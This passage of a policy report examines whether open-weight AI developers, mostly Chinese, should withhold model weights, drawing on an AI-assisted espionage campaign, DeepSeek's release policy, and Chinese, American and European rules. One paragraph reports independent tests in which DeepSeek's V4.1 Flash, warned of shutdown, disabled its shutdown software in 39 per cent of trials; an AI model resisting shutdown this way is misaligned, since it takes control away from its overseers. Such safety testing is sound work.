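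CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets were compromised, though it had only moderate confidence in some cases. It confirmed that the hackers were active inside nine organisations after breaking in. ARTEX's speed is better established. It sometimes exceeded 1,500 commands an hour, while a person typing manages up to 40. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that CrowdStrike thinks such tools will let small teams attack many targets at once.

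The case shows that a model from a leading open-weight developer was good enough for a serious espionage campaign, but not that open weights made the campaign possible. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the hackers ran downloaded weights or used DeepSeek through a hosted service. If they used a service, its operator could have cut them off, and the case would be an example of weak monitoring.

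Vapor Panda probably had alternatives. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala reports in *AI बना साइबर जासूसी का हथियार* that the group also used another commercial AI model, which suggests that ARTEX doesn't depend on DeepSeek. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 by then, so if DeepSeek had withheld its weights, the hackers could presumably have switched to one of these, though perhaps at greater expense. In one break-in, the agents that planned the attack read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text by which model use is priced. At the average prices in AISI's test, that many tokens would cost about $17 with V4-Pro, $640 with GLM-5.2 and $1,200 with Opus 4.6. An intelligence service could afford any of these, but the difference might matter to a small criminal group attacking 200 targets.

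The hackers mainly used a DeepSeek model even though GLM-5.3 was available and scored higher on Epoch AI's cyber index, which is also mild evidence that attackers don't always look for the most capable open weights. They may have chosen on price or habit. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and had counted 126 in October when it spoke to CyberScoop. A breakdown of those attacks by model, and of what the attackers did when a model became unavailable, would be much better evidence about substitution than a single campaign.

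### What this means for cyberattacks

On balance, the evidence on hacking suggests that most open-weight developers would achieve nothing by withholding their models unilaterally. If a company's model is no better than GLM-5.3 at any price that matters to an attacker, withholding it would protect almost nobody.

By contrast, restraint by the leading company seems to delay comparable open weights by a modest one or two months. Hospitals often can't install a software fix in that time, and Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week.

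A few leading companies would achieve more by holding back together. If Z.ai and Moonshot had both kept their weights private from June, attackers would have had to use V4-Pro until DeepSeek, Xiaomi or another developer caught up. This is a reason for agreements among the leaders, even incomplete ones.

Closed developers have gained the most time by withholding weights. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. Nobody else published an equally capable model in those months, so Anthropic's restraint did not depend on other developers holding back too.

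### What this means for biology

No comparable measurements exist for biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests, and CAISI's biology questions tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2's near-tie with DeepSeek on Olympiad science problems suggests that the two know similar amounts of textbook biology, but it is weak evidence of how well either could guide a novice through laboratory work.

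The gpt-oss tests remain the best comparison of open models on dangerous biology, but they are more than a year old and their results varied by task. Developers that filter their training data may also have created differences between models that general science scores don't reveal. So a developer can't yet claim that rivals offer the same help and that withholding a biologically capable model would therefore be pointless. It would first have to test the rivals' models with the same fine-tuning it applies to its own.

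If open-weight developers turn out to be as close in biology as in hacking, the case for nearly universal participation becomes much stronger. One company's restraint would then give people developing and manufacturing a vaccine only six more weeks, which is too little time to help them much.

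## Whether the least cautious developers can be brought to hold back

If the leading open-weight developers held back together, they could delay attackers for longer than any one of them could alone. Each would have to choose to hold back or be required to by its government. Most of these developers are Chinese, and they won their users by giving weights away. In autumn 2026, several of them began to limit what they published, and the Chinese government drafted rules that could eventually make such limits mandatory.

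### What publishing weights earns

A developer that publishes its weights gives up sales, because customers with suitable hardware can run the model without paying and other hosting companies can undercut the developer's own service. In return it gets users. China's industry ministry counted more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models by July 2026, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The number of users must be far smaller, but it is still large. Some of them fix faults, write tools and adapt the model to new uses, at no cost to the developer.

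ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that Chinese developers gave up revenue by releasing their models' weights and gained trust, worldwide use and a recognised name. This trade suits companies that are slightly behind. A foreign bank has little reason to pay an unfamiliar company for the fifth-best chatbot, but it may try a model it can inspect and run on its own machines.

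Openness doesn't fully explain Kimi K3's success. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the model took first place from Claude Fable 5 on a popular ranking for web-page programming within a day of its launch. Moonshot had not yet published the weights at that point.

As a developer catches up, it has more to gain by keeping its weights private. As an invented example, suppose that publishing a model is worth 30 to a company in users, free improvements and reputation. If the company has the fifth-best model, keeping the weights private might bring in extra sales worth 10, so it publishes. If it has the second-best, the extra sales might be worth 60, so it withholds. A company could therefore become more restrained without considering misuse at all. The example also suggests that the companies that keep publishing longest will be those whose models are capable enough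 to be dangerous but not quite competitive enough to sell.

Restraint by rivals increases a developer's incentive to release its weights. If five developers share the demand for downloadable models equally and four of them stop publishing, the fifth could end up with as many as five times the users. This gain from being the only one to release can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, and it makes an agreement to withhold weights hard to keep.

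A developer that refuses to withhold its weights can still be willing to remove a dangerous ability, because that is a much smaller sacrifice. Most customers who want help with reports or spreadsheets won't notice that a model can't break into a telephone network. The seventh developer in the earlier example valued full protection at 1 and lost 1.5 by withholding its weights, so it released them whatever the others did. Suppose it loses only 0.3 by removing the ability, and the public gets 70 per cent of full protection if every developer does the same. If all of them take part, it gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. It will therefore prefer to take part if it sees at least a 43 per cent chance (0.3/0.7) that all the others will.

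It should be easier to get the least cautious developers to hold back on biology than on hacking. Few customers need help making a virus more contagious, whereas many pay for programming help, and finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

### The restraint of autumn 2026

Tencent and Moonshot chose the cheaper kind of restraint, which was to weaken their models' cyber functions. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent did this to Hy4 before releasing it in early November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They add that the recent Chinese models are better at defence than their predecessors. They give no test scores, so it is unclear how much ability was removed or how much of it a skilled user could restore with further training. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Beijing safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing attack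 material from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well, though no method removes the risk completely.

Alibaba went further by keeping the weights of its latest flagship private, but this is weaker evidence of caution. The company had offered some earlier flagships, including Qwen3-Max in 2025, only as paid hosted services, and it still gives away smaller Qwen models. A company that wanted to charge for its best model and use the free ones as advertising would do the same.

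Several developers have also let outsiders examine their models. Tencent and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, recently hired outside evaluators, according to Hoje Macau, and DeepSeek promised Concordia AI that it would not alter or veto the findings of the evaluation it had commissioned. Fangcun tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash without the company's help. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier versions in several of 34 tests, but that in 39 per cent of trials, after a warning that shutdown was coming, it disabled the software meant to shut it down. Fangcun used DeepSeek's hosted service and mostly tested how the model behaves when left to work alone, so its results provide little evidence of what an attacker could do with the weights.

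### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek had previously said very little publicly about its testing. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relayed a report that the company had privately assessed its models for serious risks. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the documentation for V3.2, released in December 2025, mentioned no pre-release safety tests. DeepSeek may have run some without publishing the results. The policy it published on 3 December 2026 commits it to issuing a model card with every general-purpose model, summarising the test results and the reasons for the release decision.

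The 12-page summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each, 程 explains that DeepSeek's testers ask what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. They assess open weights separately from the web and API services. If the company plans to open a model, they test it without the company's server-side filters. They then assign the model a level in each area.

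| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | The normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference group | A "red line" analysis, protections that preferably last after release, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference group | A red-line analysis showing a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally |

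Whatever the level, DeepSeek promises not to proceed if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. It may then pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news service.

The strictest condition applies only to a model that matches or surpasses the world's leading systems in a particular area. DeepSeek's models have seldom been that good. On the British government's short hacking tasks in July, V4-Pro was about five months behind the closed frontier and also behind GLM-5.2. That score would have put it in L1 for hacking if DeepSeek had been releasing it that month. L1 models can still do harm. The hackers CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda mainly used a DeepSeek model for their campaign, although the higher-scoring GLM-5.3 was available.

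The threshold for L3 also rises as closed models improve, as does the threshold for the top level in the guidelines that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. If a DeepSeek model reaches a dangerous ability six months after the best closed models, it will probably fall into L2, even if it is the first open-weight model with that ability.

L2 is therefore the most important of the three for the shared safety level. The first open release of an ability that closed models already have will usually fall under L2, and the outcome depends on how the ethics committee uses its power of approval. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 adds that it can invite outside experts when necessary. Nobody outside the company has a vote, and outsiders can't check a safety margin that DeepSeek records only internally.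 Both 程 and 刘 doubt that a self-imposed policy resolves much, and 刘 wonders whether the company will follow it when safety conflicts with profit.

The policy does address one weakness of marginal-risk tests, which is that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. DeepSeek's staff must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, so they should notice if this happens. It is less clear what they must do about it, particularly for an L1 model.

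### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three tests. ChinaTalk compares these tests with the models available at the time.

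| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that met it in October |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 10²⁶ operations | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| World-leading ability | A place in the global top ten | Open to interpretation |

The top-ten test is by far the broadest. A model can qualify on overall performance, a particular skill, usage, safety or training efficiency, and the ministries haven't said whose rankings count. Read literally, the test could cover DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on popularity alone. The model is far from the most capable in the world, but in the week after its release it was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models.

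None of the three tests measures danger directly. ChinaTalk thinks the frontier-model controls are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property, and classes the controls on hacking tools as security measures. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence for some technology that helps people find software flaws. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the bans depend partly on whether a system targets sensitive networks such as critical infrastructure. A general-purpose model would probably fall outside these bans, but a developer might remove hacking skills anyway to avoid a dispute over whether they apply.

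The ministry wants most open releases to go ahead. In its published answers to reporters (2026), it promised automatic licences for publishing AI technology as open source, so a company could normally export as soon as it had filed the paperwork. Technology already in the public domain would need no licence, and neither would access through an app or API. If the ministry keeps its promise, Moonshot could publish another model the size of Kimi K3 after filing little more than a form.

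A licence of this sort still gives the government a new means of control, because officials could later stop granting it automatically. The licence would also apply to every Chinese developer at once. A company that held back under such a rule wouldn't lose users to a domestic rival, which would remove one of the main reasons to publish.

#### What is already in force

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, including those already under way. Registration covers sales of the technology, licences for its use abroad, and transfers of its ownership or control to a foreign company. ChinaTalk notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. It also says that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with an interim system like this.

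It hasn't stopped open releases. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 17 October, one day after the announcement. Five days later, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). The broadcaster had an obvious interest in showing that the system worked smoothly, and registering an export is a separate step from getting the licence that the draft would require.

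The licensing rules were still a draft when Jincheng Tongda & Neal described them on 17 November, two days after public comments closed. The firm warned companies not to treat the promised automatic licences as already in effect.

### What made them hold back

The timing suggests that the state influenced Moonshot and Tencent, which reduced their models' offensive abilities just as Beijing was proposing to ban exports of AI attack tools. According to 經濟通's report, the ministries had been preparing the draft since the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies, so those companies could have known about it for months. Tencent may therefore have had time to filter its training data in response. Three or four weeks alone looks too short, since filtering has to start well before a release.

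In early November, China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up safety standards for AI developers, and the government warned that the most advanced models showed signs of escaping human control.

Commercial interest explains Alibaba's decision at least as well. Keeping the weights private protects sales of the company's best model, and the draft's automatic licences would have let Alibaba publish them anyway. Developers may also have feared appearing next in a report like CrowdStrike's, which named DeepSeek's model as the hackers' main tool.

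There is less evidence that the Chinese companies were responding to one another. Several changed course within weeks of each other, but pressure from their shared government would produce the same pattern. American companies had been restricting their most capable cyber models for longer, and their example may have influenced the Chinese companies. The developers' own worries may also have influenced them. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would be enough to do real harm.

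European law may also have influenced DeepSeek. The four risk areas in DeepSeek's policy closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks signatories to write and follow a framework for "systemic risk", a term DeepSeek also uses. The policy would be useful to show European regulators, though the resemblance doesn't prove that the company was preparing to deal with them.

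What the developers do next should help to separate these explanations.

| Main influence | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| The Chinese state | Developers cut the abilities named in the rules, mainly in models they let people download, and restore them if the final rules are looser |
| One another | A developer follows a rival's restraint and drops its own soon after the rival does |
| Commercial interest | A developer withholds only models it can sell, and publishes them once it has something better |
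| Concern about misuse | Cuts extend to biology and to hosted models, even where no rule requires them and they cost sales |

Comparing hosted and downloadable versions would be especially informative, because the draft doesn't treat API access as an export. A developer worried only about the rules could remove hacking skills from the published weights and leave them in its hosted service. Biology is another useful test, because Ding and Anderson describe cuts only to cyber abilities. If the same companies publish their next models with dangerous biological skills intact, Yao's warning will have had little effect.

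For now, government objections seem to be the best explanation for the cuts to cyber capabilities, and sales the best explanation for Alibaba keeping its flagship model closed. If so, developers will give up an ability that few customers want when their government objects to it. That is useful, but withholding a popular model for public safety would require much more restraint.

### What other governments can reach

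#### American controls on chips and copying

American restrictions on chip sales affect how quickly Chinese developers can build and run capable models, but do not directly affect whether they publish the weights. The restrictions are also becoming less effective. DeepSeek announced on 1 December that it was serving large numbers of V4.1 Flash users on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据* (2026) reports that each Huawei card earned only about 37 per cent as much as an unnamed competitor's. That figure is for running a finished model, which is easier than training a new one.

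A shortage of chips may even encourage a developer to publish its model's weights. A company that can't serve foreign customers from its own machines can still win them by letting other companies host its model.

Restrictions on distillation likewise work by making it harder to catch up. In July 2026, senior American officials talked of investigating and sanctioning Chinese companies for copying leading American models this way, and China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) objected. In an advisory on 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale" and recommended defences to American firms. The ministry replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Better defences could lengthen the open models' lag behind closed ones, which would give hospitals and software companies more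 time. But the advisory only makes recommendations, and a developer with a finished model still has the same choice about whether to release it openly.

#### Sanctions lists and bans on use

The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese trade-control centre. The listing mainly limits the companies' business with the American military, but it can also deter other customers and investors. Alibaba sued the Pentagon over the listing. The Entity List is a stronger tool because American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to a company on it. But in June the Commerce Department postponed adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to that list, according to the Shenzhen commerce bureau's weekly bulletin (2026).

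Being listed by the Pentagon would work as a penalty for careless releases only if a company could avoid it by being careful. The Pentagon selects companies for their suspected links to China's armed forces, so keeping Qwen's weights private does not protect Alibaba from being listed. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave governments a reason to join because joining ended the restrictions.

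Bans on government use have a similar flaw. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked DeepSeek's app or kept it off official devices by the time CSIS published *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. These bans address the app's transfer of data to China. They cost DeepSeek some business, but an attacker doesn't need the app, and a foreign company worried about its data can download the weights and run the model on its own machines. A ban on the hosted service may therefore make publishing open weights more attractive to DeepSeek, which lists local control of data among its reasons for doing so.

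None of these American measures limits what Meta, OpenAI or Nvidia may publish. In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export control on model weights, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations that China later proposed. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

#### Testing

Governments don't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model, so American and British testers were able to examine GLM-5.2 soon after its release. Their results help defenders decide what to fix first and make it harder for a company to claim that its model is harmless or adds nothing to what rivals have published. But testing after release can't keep the weights from anyone, and no American agency can compel a company in Beijing or Hangzhou to cooperate with testing before release.

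#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a direct duty on open-weight developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵, which is over that threshold but only a fifth of the computation that would trigger China's own test.

Open-source developers are exempt from some of the EU AI Act's paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. They must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, including by offering its weights for download, wherever the company is based. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining companies in August 2026, by up to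 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act has more force against Mistral or Meta, which have staff and customers in Europe, than against a Chinese start-up with neither. The Commission could fine such a start-up but might struggle to collect. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which is effective for a hosted service but nearly useless once people have copied the weights. The act requires a developer to keep the risks acceptable, but doesn't forbid publishing a dangerous model as such. The dispute is likely to be over what counts as acceptable for weights whose safeguards anyone can remove.

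### Where these measures stop working

China's draft rules exempt technology that is already public, so they wouldn't apply to Kimi K3 or any other open model available before the rules take effect. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to rush out their next large models before the rules become final. The draft could therefore briefly speed up the spread of advanced models, which it is meant to control.

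Developers can also stay just under a numerical limit. A company that wants to avoid licensing can build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters instead of 2.1 trillion and lose little ability. Limits on computation also weaken as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, like the costs in the earlier example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below China's limit and only just above Europe's.

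A ranking avoids this problem, but the bar for the top ten rises as the best models improve, so a model can drop out of the rankings while remaining just as useful to an attacker. The Chinese ministries intend to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated. That makes sense for protecting trade secrets but is the wrong rule for preventing misuse, since a model that can help start an epidemic is no safer two years later.

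Developers may leave a country whose rules they dislike, though China has made this harder. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, had already moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese regulators still had the deal reversed. The draft would bring similar transfers under export control. It would do less to stop a few engineers from leaving and starting again than to stop a company from taking its technology abroad.

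The hardest case is a government that gains from careless releases. In a speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged attendees to encourage open source, though he also warned about the speed of AI's advance. Open models give China influence in countries that can't afford American services, and the commerce ministry has promised easier exports to members of a new World AI Cooperation Organisation. The United States has a similar interest in the world building on American models. Either government might accept limits on a capability it fears and still refuse a general limit on open weights.

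Hacking may be a worse subject for such a deal than biology, because a state that attacks foreign networks can benefit from capable tools, while an epidemic would probably reach its own people. Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models. Neither government mentioned the plan in its statement after the summit.
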